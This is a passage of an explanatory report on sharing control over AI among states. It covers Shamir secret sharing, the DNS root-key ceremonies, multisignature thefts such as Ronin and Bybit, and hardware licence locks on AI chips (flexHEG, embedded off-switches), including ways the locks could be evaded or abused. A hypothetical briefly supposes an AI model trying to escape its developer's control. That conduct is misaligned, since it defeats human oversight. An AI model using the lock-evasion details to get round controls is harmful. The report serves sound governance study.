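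Real systems use primes with dozens of digits, so a guess has almost no chance of being right. Faster computers do not help, because the possible answers are equally likely and no calculation can show which one is correct.

Shamir recommended a threshold of just over half the shares. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the secret can still be recovered after an accident destroys two shares, and it stays safe even if a thief then steals two of the remaining three. He also showed how to give people unequal power by giving them different numbers of shares. In a company with a threshold of three, the president could hold three shares, each vice-president two and other executives one. States negotiating over AI could do the same to give larger powers more weight, though a state with as many shares as the threshold could act alone.

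### Using a key without assembling it

After holders 1, 2 and 5 have recovered the secret, each of them knows it and can use it alone. This is a serious problem for a key that signs orders, because after meeting to approve one order, any of the three could issue the next without the others. It may not matter for a secret needed only once, such as the location of a buried document.

Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. A digital signature is a number that only someone with a private key can compute for a given message, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. Three executives insert cards bearing their shares into a machine, which rebuilds the company's private key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir notes that the machine needs no protection against inspection, since it stores no secrets between cheques. But it briefly holds the whole key,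 and anyone who had tampered with it could keep a copy.

*Threshold signing* removes that moment, because the holders use their shares to produce a joint signature without ever assembling the key. In a toy version, the signature is the message multiplied by the key, so the message 2 and the key 6 give 12. Each holder multiplies their share by their weight and by the message. Modulo 17, holder 1 gets 2, holder 2 gets 3 and holder 5 gets 7. They announce these numbers, which add up to 12, and nobody has computed the key. In the toy version anyone could divide 12 by 2 to find the key, so real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody knows how to reverse. The holders can also generate the key jointly, each contributing a random part, so that no dealer ever knows it. Every new order then needs at least three holders to cooperate.

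A *multisignature* is a simpler arrangement in which an instruction is valid only with signatures from a set number of separate keys. Each holder has a complete key, and a computer checks the signatures against a list of valid keys and counts them. Outsiders can see who signed, whereas a threshold signature usually looks like one person's signature. People subject to a halt on AI would have good reason to want to know which governments ordered it. It is also easy to remove a holder by deleting their key from the list. But the rule exists only in the program that counts the signatures, so anyone who can change that program can change the rule.

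*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a way to restart an AI agent that has halted because its monitoring failed. The agent may not clear the halt itself. A registered person must sign a decision to resume, and a stricter, multisignature version requires k different people to sign. The signatures give permission to start, and only to a single agent. When Fernandez required two signatures, the software rejected all 2,000 attempts to resume with only one key. This suggests that the software enforces the rule correctly, but the basic design does not protect against stolen keys or malicious keyholders, and the stricter version does so only until an attacker controls k keys.

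### Dishonest dealers and stolen shares

Shamir's scheme assumes that the dealer is honest. A dishonest dealer could give holder 5 a share of 5 instead of 4. Holders 1, 2 and 3 would still recover the secret, 6, but holders 1, 2 and 5 would get 9, and nobody would have noticed the error beforehand. A state that distributed shares of a shutdown key could sabotage its rivals' shares in this way.

*Verifiable secret sharing* lets holders check their shares when they receive them. In Paul Feldman's 1987 method, the dealer announces disguised versions of the numbers that define the curve. For the curve above, the dealer could raise 64 to the powers 6, 5 and 3, keep the remainders after division by 103, and announce 81, 93 and 9. Holder 5 raises 64 to the power of their share, 4, and gets 61, again keeping the remainder. They then compute 81 × 93⁵ × 9²⁵ in the same way and also get 61, which shows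 that the share lies on the curve. With a false share of 5, the first calculation would have given 93 instead. With numbers this small, anyone could work backwards from 81 to the secret, but with very large ones nobody knows a practical way to do it.

Shares also become less safe with time, because a thief could steal one this year, another next year and a third the year after. Shamir proposed replacing the shares regularly while keeping the same secret. Adding 4x + x² to the example curve changes every share but not the value at zero. Holders 1 to 5 now have 2, 6, 1, 4 and 15. A thief who combines the old shares of holders 1 and 2 with the new share of holder 5 gets 5, which is not the secret. Later methods let the holders refresh their shares together without a dealer.

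Refreshing works only if people destroy their old shares. Any three people who kept theirs could still recover the secret, whether they are current or former holders. Shamir points out that someone who leaves has given up their share only when even they can't access it, which is hard for anyone else to verify. If states shared a key for controlling AI and some later left the agreement, the remaining members would do better to replace the key itself, though that means changing every machine that relies on it.

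### The internet's root key

The best-known working example of a secret guarded by international keyholders is the master key that protects the Domain Name System, which turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, at the top of the system, is a list of the servers responsible for endings such as .com and .nl. Digital signatures let computers detect a forged version of this list. The master key, called the key signing key, is used to authenticate the working keys that sign the list day to day. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, manages the master key through the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA).

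ICANN keeps the master key inside tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has seven volunteer "cryptographic officers", and activating a device takes three of seven smart cards, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 current officers from 13 countries, including Chile, Tanzania and Sri Lanka, and only one is American. Officers may not be directly affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.

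About four times a year, officers travel to one of the sites to approve the working keys for the next three months, in a ceremony that usually lasts three to four hours. At least 13 people must attend, including an outside auditor and two people who open separate safes. ICANN streams the ceremony online and publishes the script and software. In 2026 IANA announced the root key's sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions.

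The officers' cards stay in deposit boxes inside one of the safes, and each officer keeps only the metal key to a box, according to RIPE NCC (2020), which coordinates internet addresses in Europe and nearby regions. ICANN therefore physically holds both the master key and the cards that activate it.

Seven other volunteers hold smart cards themselves and could help restore the master key from an encrypted backup after a disaster. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires five of the seven cards for this. Each year the volunteers typically send IANA a photograph of their card beside a secret phrase to prove that they still have it. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* suggests keeping the card in a bank deposit box, and says that IANA will plan a new split if more than one card goes missing. Losing three would make recovery impossible.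 One of the original seven, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, died in 2021, and his successor took over the following year.

### Getting round the officers

Two emergencies in 2020 showed how much the ceremony depends on the officers. In February, a faulty lock kept staff out of one of the safes. Kim Davies, who runs IANA for ICANN, recounts in *Root KSK Management in 2020* (2020) that a locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling it open while everyone worried that the officers would have to fly home. The ceremony took place four days late.

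Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. ICANN considered drilling open their deposit boxes, as it had once done with the boxes of two officers who resigned. Instead, four of the seven officers sent their credentials to staff in Los Angeles, who stood in for them while the officers watched by video and could interrupt. Davies said that spreading people around the world to prevent collusion is "basically your worst enemy" in such an emergency.

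The staff also approved nine months of working keys instead of three. This was sensible because the signatures expire, and if nobody renewed them, computers that check signatures would eventually stop accepting the root zone, much as Mark Nitzberg's proposed AI chips would stop without fresh messages. When keyholders give permission for a longer period in advance, a missed meeting matters less, but a refusal also takes longer to have any effect.

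Under a 3-of-7 rule, five officers at a site could in theory block a ceremony by staying away. In practice, ICANN could proceed without them, because it designed the sites to work without the minimum number of officers in an emergency. According to Davies, the conditions for proceeding this way were not well defined before 2020. ICANN has since written procedures for when officers are unavailable, set out in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025).

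The officers are better understood as witnesses. Davies says the design aims above all to prevent undetected access, because ICANN can replace the key if it knows someone has misused it. An ICANN employee could drill the boxes, but not secretly, and ICANN would have to explain itself to engineers worldwide. The design protects well against secret misuse but less well against an organisation prepared to act openly.

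In 2008, the US government consulted on how to sign the root zone. One option, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have divided the master key among two or more organisations. This would have been much closer to dual-key control of nuclear weapons, because no single organisation would have held the whole key. The design that ICANN adopted spreads the cards among people from many countries but leaves one organisation, in one country, in charge of the machines.

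### The key change of 2026

On 11 October 2026 ICANN replaced the master key for only the second time. It had generated the new key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025 to give computers time to adopt it. Many of the computers that look up internet addresses adopt a new key automatically after detecting it for 30 days. Before the change, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the computers sending it data had adopted the new key.

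Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes two such problems. An administrator reported that some older mail servers could no longer look up signed addresses and had stopped delivering email, and the owner of a home router found that it had only the old key. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules the old key's deletion for 29 April and the creation of another new key for the next day.

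The officers cannot make the world accept a new key, however many of them agree. Thousands of internet providers, companies and software makers decide which key their computers trust, and they could in principle agree to trust a different one, so ICANN has a strong reason to keep them satisfied. Makers of AI chips could deny buyers this choice by building the trusted keys into the hardware so that the owner cannot change them.

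### A lost key at the cryptographers' association

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptographers, lost the result of its 2025 election. Members voted through Helios, an online system that keeps individual ballots secret. Decrypting the result required all three parts of a key, each held by a different trustee, and one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that recovering the result was technically impossible (statement forwarded to a mailing list in Gutmann, 2025, *When your security is too secure*).

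The association had chosen a 3-of-3 rule so that no two trustees could collude to read people's votes. The cryptographers evidently considered this a bigger danger than locking themselves out, according to heise online's *WTF*. Ignorance was not the problem, since Yung is an eminent cryptographer who co-wrote a well-known 1995 paper on refreshing shares. He resigned as a trustee, Slashdot reported, and the association reran the election with the same candidates from 21 November to 20 December (dates from DIGIT).

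The new rule required only two of the three trustees. If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing their key, a 3-of-3 rule fails about 3% of the time and a 2-of-3 rule about 0.03%. But readers who commented on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quickly pointed out that any two trustees can now collude. One of them suggested a 3-of-5 rule, which would survive the loss of two keys and, like the original 3-of-3 rule, take three dishonest people to break. It allows more possible conspiracies, since there are ten ways to choose three people from five, but that seems a minor drawback. The association would mainly have had to find two more trustees.

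Members could vote again after the election result was lost, but losing a key to a shared control over AI would be more serious. Under a 3-of-3 rule, one lost key would act as an accidental veto over either halts or development, depending on the design, until the parties replaced it. A government could also lose its key on purpose and claim it was an accident.

### Nine keys and one company

Ronin is a cryptocurrency network built for the online game *Axie Infinity*. In 2022, players moved money between Ronin and the Ethereum network through a "bridge", which released funds when five of nine computers, called validators, signed a withdrawal. In theory, a thief had to compromise five separate keyholders.

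The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation of people with a stake in the game. In November 2021 the DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf, to help with a rush of new users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. On 23 March 2022 attackers who had broken into Sky Mavis's systems used the company's four keys and the DAO's permission to take 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in a dollar-linked currency, worth about $600 million in total. Nobody noticed until six days later, when a user tried to withdraw money and could not. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers.

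The signatures were valid and the software counted them correctly, but the 5-of-9 rule had in effect become a 1-of-1 rule, because a single break-in was enough. Sky Mavis had reached this position by helping out during a busy month, without conspiring with anyone.

Sky Mavis then raised the threshold to eight of nine and promised to bring in more validators from outside. A higher threshold forces a thief to find more keys, but it also lets any two validators block withdrawals by failing or refusing to sign. Adding independent validators was the better remedy. Fernandez's rule that each signature must come from a different person would not have exposed the problem, since the nine keys belonged to nine registered validators. Somebody would have had to check who could use each key, and repeat the check after November.

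### Signers who could not see what they signed

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, even though several people had signed the transaction as the rules required. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft until then.

Bybit kept much of its ether in a multisignature wallet that used software from a company called Safe. On 21 February its staff started a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. Attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the web page on which Bybit's signers reviewed transactions. The page showed the transfer the signers expected, but their devices signed a transaction that replaced the program controlling the wallet. This removed the multisignature rule and gave the attackers sole control, and they emptied the wallet at once. The FBI again blamed North Korea.

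The signers were honest and nobody stole their keys. Each had a separate device, but they all relied on the same web page to learn what they were approving, and an attacker controlled what it showed. The devices showed the real transaction, but as code that people cannot easily read. Adding more signers would have helped very little if they had looked at the same page. Keyholders who all trust a single report have the same problem, even when no attacker wrote it.

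Signers can protect themselves by checking each transaction with independently written software on a separate computer. This works well for a payment, because they only need to check the amount and the recipient. An order to halt or resume AI development would be harder to check. A keyholder could confirm that the order named a particular data centre, but would still have to rely on someone else's evidence that the system inside was dangerous.

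### When enough keyholders do agree

Keyholders can also cause a dispute by doing what the system allows. On 22 May 2025 a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the cryptocurrency network Sui. Sui has more than a hundred validators, whose voting power is proportional to the money staked with them. A transaction needs approval from more than two thirds of that power, so a little over a third is enough to block it. Many validators agreed to ignore all transactions from the thief's accounts, which froze about $162 million that the thief had not yet moved to another network.

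Getting the money back was harder than freezing it, because the validators could not produce the thief's signature. They had to change the network's software to move the money without it. At the end of May, validators and investors with about 91% of the voting power approved the change. The money went to a multisignature account held by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security company. The foundation, which supports the network, had abstained from the vote.

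The victims were pleased. Critics said that users had chosen such a network expecting that no authority could seize their money, and that a group able to freeze a thief's account could freeze anyone else's. Supporters pointed to the clear evidence of theft and the large majority in the vote. The validators used their power well, but nothing in the voting rule limited that power to thieves' accounts. They had also made the initial freeze before the vote, by informal agreement, because blocking took so few of them.

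Other networks set out their emergency powers in advance. In 2023, users of Arbitrum, another cryptocurrency network, adopted a constitution that provides for an elected security council of twelve. Any nine members can change the software immediately in an emergency, but they must explain themselves afterwards. This is clearer than an improvised agreement among validators, and users can vote members out, but the nine still decide for themselves whether there is an emergency.

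### Consent that a computer cannot check

Shamir proved that two shares out of a required three reveal nothing about the secret, however much computing power a thief has. Digital signatures offer a slightly weaker guarantee, because they depend on calculations that nobody yet knows how to reverse. None of the thefts described here involved breaking the mathematics. The software counted keys correctly, but people had assumed that each key represented an independent decision.

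Coercion is another case in which the two differ. A signature that an official makes under threat is identical to one made freely. Governments can also apply pressure without violence. Both of ICANN's sites are in the United States, so most of its officers may need American permission to attend a ceremony, and an American court could give orders to ICANN itself. An officer's Chilean or Tanzanian passport does not protect against either. For shared control over AI, the number of nationalities holding keys would matter less than whether one government could pressure enough of the holders, or seize the machines that counted their signatures.

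Designers can make some of these failures less likely. They can give holders a secret way to signal that they are under duress, as the Canadian guards at the Bomarc sites had. They can also delay when a signed order takes effect so that others have time to spot a fraud, as the Air Force did with a lone crew's vote to launch. A two-day delay on the Bybit transaction would probably have saved the money if someone had examined the transaction in that time. A delay is easy to accept for an order to resume AI development, because a mistaken start may be far worse than a short wait, but two days may be too long to wait to halt a system that is already causing harm.

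## Keys built into AI chips

Signatures can control AI development only if the machines that do the work check for them. AI chips are the natural place for this check because training a leading model takes thousands of them, few companies can make them, and a regulator can measure computing power far more easily than data or algorithms.

In 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger listed "shareable execution control" as a research direction in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. Several people or institutions would share control over whether a powerful AI system runs. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues applied a similar idea to hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They suggested that a very large training run might need digital signatures from several parties, and compared this to the coded locks on nuclear weapons. They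 also warned that each party able to withhold its signature would gain great power.

These were brief sketches. Later designers had to decide what the parties would sign and what would happen when they disagreed.

### The flexHEG design

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the fullest answer, which appeared in three parts in April 2025. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a *flexHEG*, an AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that can inspect or block whatever passes between the chip and the outside world. If anyone broke the seal, the device would wipe its secret keys and might also blow tiny fuses that ruin the chip. The self-destruct circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

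States could use these devices just to check each other's claims, for example that nobody had trained a model with more than an agreed amount of computing power. A chip's owner could always decline to provide the proof, so checking alone would not give anyone a new power to halt AI. In the more ambitious version, the guarantee processor enforces rules. It might, for example, block a chip from training a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests. Whoever can sign new rules then has power over every chip bound by them.

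### An off-switch that works by silence

Sending a distant chip an order to switch off is unreliable, because the chip's owner controls what reaches it and could block the message. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only dependable off-switch is a licence that expires unless someone renews it, like the regular messages in Mark Nitzberg's proposal. Every off-switch in hardware is therefore a form of permission to start, and a keyholder who stays silent counts as refusing.

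If a chip's licence needs signatures from all five states in a group, any one of them can stop the chip by refusing to sign. If it needs only one signature, the chip stops only when all five refuse. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest protecting against abuse by requiring only one signature. An American official who wanted to switch off a French company's chips would then need every other keyholder to withhold its signature too.

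But this protection would also cover a reckless project run by one of the keyholders, since that state would license its own chips. The rule works well for a country that fears others will shut off its chips, but it is a very poor way to halt AI development among the leading powers.

The life of a licence determines how quickly a halt takes effect. If licences last three months and come up for renewal on different dates, the average chip would keep running for about six weeks after the keyholders stopped signing. Shorter licences allow a faster halt but make it more likely that a late delivery will stop chips by accident. Licences can be delivered without the internet. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests sending them into isolated data centres through a "data diode", a link that carries data in one direction only.

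A licence can also single out one owner, whereas a rule normally applies to every chip. Rules are therefore less arbitrary, provided the keyholders can't write one that in practice hurts a particular country.

### How states would change the rules

Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme for updating the rules has three parts:

1. A small group of major states or blocs must all sign each update. The manufacturer puts their public keys into the guarantee processor when it assembles the device.
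2. Each update has an expiry date, for example three months away. A device whose update has expired locks, or falls back to some minimum set of permissions, until its owner installs a current one.
3. If the keyholders cannot agree on an update, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the life of the existing rules.

Unanimity is meant to prevent one group from using the rules against another. But it also lets the state least worried about AI block any new restriction, and a larger group is more likely to include a state that accepts high risks. Larger groups also take longer to agree, while the technology moves quickly. If the rules start out strict, the veto favours caution, because the most worried state can stop the others from loosening them. States too small to have their own key might share one as a bloc.

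The expiry date forces owners to install updates even if they dislike them. Aarne and Petrie considered an alternative in which owners would prove which version they were running and face retaliation if they fell behind. But a state could then delay installing a new restriction until after its rivals had installed it, and in the meantime do what the restriction prevented them from doing. The first versions might expire after only a month so that engineers could fix bugs quickly.

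If the rules simply expired, any keyholder could threaten to lock every chip by refusing to sign anything. The most dangerous case would be a state that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign, let everyone else's chips shut down, and keep using its own. The scheme therefore lets a majority extend the old rules.

Extensions allow a different kind of cheating. Suppose an extension needs only one signature. After all the keyholders sign a strict new update, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules for a few of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer update exists.

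Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but it also brings back the hostage problem. Chips could prove to other states which version they are running, though a government might hide some chips and claim they were lost in transit. The other states could then insist that nobody license the missing chips. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each state's signing key in a separate guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and so could not produce two conflicting updates, but they leave the details to further research. A state can prove that it signed something by showing the signature, but to prove that it did not, it would probably need evidence from every device that holds its key.

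### Three blocs and one update

Suppose blocs A, B and C each hold a key. An update needs all three signatures, an extension needs two, and the current rules expire on 31 March. In January one of A's models tries to escape its developer's control. A and B sign an update that bars training runs above a certain size, but C, whose developers are about to begin such a run, refuses.

If at least one of A and B now joins C in extending the old rules, C's training run can go ahead. The most risk-tolerant bloc has then decided for everyone, as Aarne and Petrie expect when decisions must be unanimous.

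A and B could instead let the rules lapse. C cannot extend them alone, so every device in all three blocs would lock on 1 April. Two blocs can shut down every device this way, even though they could not pass the much milder restriction they wanted. Since a lapse would also shut down their own chips, A and B would probably rather threaten a lapse than let one happen. Whether C gives in depends on which side can do without its chips for longer.

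Now suppose that no model tried to escape and C's developers are simply ahead. A and B refuse to extend the rules until C shares its technology. The devices would still lock on 1 April, because they can check signatures and dates but not why A and B refused. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage as a way to get more safety or a fairer share of the benefits.

Changing the number of signatures needed for an extension exchanges one kind of abuse for the other:

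| Blocs needed to extend the old rules | Blocs whose refusal would lock the chips | Blocs that could secretly keep the old rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |

The blocs could also drop unanimity and let any two of them change the rules. A and B could then impose the limit on C without shutting anything else down, as halting a dangerous project requires. But they could also impose a rule that slowed the type of chip C mostly uses, so Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block an update alone.

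They put that number at n − k votes, which is one too few. In this example n is 3 and k is 2, so C has n − k votes, but A and B can still outvote it. Blocking an update takes n − k + 1 votes, or two here. The difference could matter in a treaty with weighted votes. If an update needed 67 votes out of 100, a state that had bargained for 33 would have no veto, because blocking the update would take 34.

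Petrie and Aarne point out that an update can also change who signs later updates and how many signatures they need. If two blocs' signatures were enough, A and B could remove C's key from the list, and every chip in C's territory would accept the change as valid. The thieves who robbed Bybit did something similar when they got its staff to sign a change that removed the multisignature rule. If updates required unanimity, C could block its own removal. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a fixed range. Changes to the list of keyholders probably need the highest threshold, because they affect every later vote.

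### Permissions that survive a dispute

Locking a chip stops hospitals and researchers from using it as well as reckless developers. The flexHEG designers therefore propose a "baseline ruleset", a minimum set of permissions that a device keeps when its current rules expire. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. The ruleset might allow any computation on a small group of chips with slow connections to the outside world, and particular tasks that the authorities had irrevocably approved, such as running an existing model they judged safe.

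With a generous baseline, a lapse on 1 April would leave existing AI services running and stop only the development of new systems. Each bloc would have less to fear from the others, and might more readily accept majority voting on the rules. But A and B would also lose less by letting the rules lapse, so C would have more reason to take their threat seriously.

Aarne and Petrie also consider a version in which every keyholder can veto AI development, while chips used only to run existing models stay on the baseline. Development would then continue only if all the major parties consented, a requirement Aarne and Petrie think is defensible given what is at stake for everyone. Each party could halt development on its own, though the baseline would limit what else it could stop.

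Nobody can take the baseline away, which is its strength but also makes it risky. The keyholders could not force owners to fix a loophole in it. People may discover how dangerous a model is only years after someone has irrevocably approved it. If one state could grant such approvals alone, it could exempt its own projects from the common rules. The designers would also have to choose how much computing the baseline allows, and allowing too much would defeat the purpose of the locks. Aarne and Petrie think the whole feature would be very hard to build into early devices.

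David "davidad" Dalrymple, who came up with the original flexHEG concept, wanted a stronger protection. The rules would restrict future rules, so that no update could, for example, make chips report on their owners. This guards against arbitrary power more directly than any voting threshold, because it would bind the keyholders even when they all agreed.

Permanently preventing the keyholders from giving chips certain kinds of rules is probably not feasible, at least at first. Petrie, Dalrymple and colleagues explain that engineers would need a formal language for writing rules, with exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch". They would also need a permanent bottom layer of software that was correct from the start. A ban on rules that disadvantage a particular state would be even harder to define, since a limit on one kind of chip can look neutral and still hurt one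 country far more than others. Even if engineers solved these problems, the keyholders might not agree to limit their own power.

A ratchet, under which rules can only become looser, is much easier to build. If installing updates is voluntary, owners will install only those that give them more freedom, so no majority can use an update to cripple a rival. But the keyholders could not add a restriction when they discovered a new danger, or make owners repair a security flaw. The first rules would therefore have to be very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a ratchet, introduced after a major incident, that starts by banning nearly all large computations and adds exceptions as evidence of safety accumulates. If each exception needed every keyholder's signature, the most cautious one would determine how quickly the rules loosened. Computations small enough to be legal from the start might also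 become dangerous as algorithms improved.

### Thousands of locks in one chip

A single guarantee processor gives attackers a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed in September 2025 to spread the lock through the chip instead, in thousands of small "security blocks". Each block would perform some simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would work as follows:

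1. When the chip is switched on, the block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random number that it will use only once. The chip's owner passes this number to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number, which prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuit. If the signature is valid, the allowance goes up.
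5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops doing its job and the chip's calculations fail.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the working circuits right next to them, whereas someone attacking a computer usually needs to succeed only once. The blocks would use several different designs, some without any cryptography, so that one discovery could not defeat them all. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

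Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign a licence, but the purpose is to stop a thief who steals one key from unlocking every chip. Petrie deliberately leaves open who should decide which chips get licences. The hardware does not settle this either. If the parties used threshold signing, the chip would receive one ordinary signature, which would look the same whether five governments had agreed to it or one government had obtained the others' shares of the key. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents through signed computing licences, likewise places authority with whoever holds the signing key, whether that is a regulator or a required number of representatives signing together.

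If the public key is wired into the circuit, neither the chip's owner nor anyone else can replace it. If a state left the agreement and kept its share of the signing key, the remaining members could refresh their own shares but could not switch the existing chips to a new key. Losing the signing key would be even worse, because every chip that relied on it would permanently stop working. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in widely separated places, though each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

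*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes hardware that can slow AI workloads to varying degrees. It calls a complete shutdown too drastic, since not every threat requires one and it would disrupt other work on the same system. Slowing chips by mistake would do less harm than shutting them off by mistake, so keyholders might also use this power more readily.

### A lock that rivals can trust

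A state will not let its AI industry depend on locks that a rival could have sabotaged. Aarne and Petrie propose an open design that experts from all sides can inspect, with representatives of each bloc present in the factories. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one sabotaged device if there were 1,000 of them, and over 99% if there were 5,000. They would still have to recognise the sabotage in the devices they tested.

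If the blocs could not agree on one design, each could build its own guarantee processor, and every device would contain both. The device would lock if their outputs ever differed, which makes this a 2-of-2 rule for running the chip. A backdoor in one processor could not permit forbidden work, because the other's output would not match. But a hidden flaw in either processor could stop permitted work by producing a false output at a chosen moment, which leaves each side a possible way to cause a halt.

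### What exists at the end of 2026

Nobody is close to deploying these locks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) assessed twenty proposed mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, including counting computations and enforcing limits on the chip, were the least developed. H100 chips already have counters that track their calculations, but the manufacturer built these for debugging, and a determined owner could probably interfere with them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari judged tamper-resistant counting plausible but said it had no working prototype.

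Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such counting fully, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. If they had started in April 2026, the counting would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. The 2027 target now looks unachievable for the full design, though simpler versions might come sooner.

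The US Congress is considering a much weaker requirement. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that he was planning a bill. It would have regulators write rules for tracking exported AI chips and for preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, focuses on tracking.

A House committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), it would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. Periodic audits at the buyer's site could be enough, so a chip might comply without containing any lock. The decision would also rest with one official, because the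 Commerce Secretary would have to consult the secretaries of state, defence and energy but would not need their consent. The same is largely true of the Homeland Security Secretary under the AI Kill Switch Act.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the leading AI chip company Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. The company already offers customers an optional monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could show which country their chips are in.

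The act is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders want to attach to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), but Congress had not yet passed the package. The Chinese government had already denounced the measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A tracking system that the United States designs to enforce its own export controls may produce useful technology, but China has little reason to trust a shared lock developed from it.

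### Chips without the lock

Even a perfect lock would control only the chips that contained it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. It would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for newer chips to make those without it useless for leading AI development. The total would be 3.7 to 7.9 years, or longer if companies slow their purchases of new chips.

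Retrofitting could shorten the wait. Engineers might replace the network card that connects a chip to its neighbours with one that also acts as the guarantee processor, and protect the equipment with seals and cameras. Updating the software built into existing chips would be quicker still, but less secure against an owner with physical access. All these methods need owners to cooperate, and some owners are already hiding their chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls.

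*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) offers a more hopeful comparison, with leaded petrol and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments phased these out over many years by holding new production to stricter standards while old products remained in use. If every new AI chip had to meet such a standard, the share of computing power outside the system would shrink in the same way.

The comparison with refrigerators works better for ordinary regulation than for a halt. Old refrigerators did less harm each year as they wore out and people replaced them. Old AI chips wear out too, but better algorithms let those that remain do more with the same computing power. Old chips could fall to a few per cent of the world's computing power while their owners became able to train more dangerous models. Aarne and Petrie propose keeping a register of large stocks of older chips and relying partly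 on intelligence agencies to find the hidden ones.

Old chips, which need no licence, would also affect the bargaining between keyholders. If bloc A had a large stock of them and B and C did not, A could let everyone's licences lapse and continue development on its old chips. A's threat to withhold its signature would then be much more believable than the same threat from B or C, even though the three blocs had equal votes. States that expect such an agreement therefore have a reason to stockpile unlocked chips before it begins.

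## Shared control by charter and treaty

Governments could divide control by founding an organisation and agreeing on who votes, how many votes a decision needs and who can veto it. Locks on AI chips are years away and would not control older chips. The organisation's rules could apply sooner and cover every chip a member owns, but they work only if members obey them.

Some proposals would use voting rules to govern a single joint developer of the most advanced AI. Its members would stop building such systems elsewhere, so the organisation would decide whether that work went ahead at all. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a global project of this kind, the Multinational AGI Consortium, to avoid a race between developers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can.) The research organisation Forethought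 has since suggested specific voting shares, using a 1960s satellite network as its model.

### Intelsat's votes in 1964

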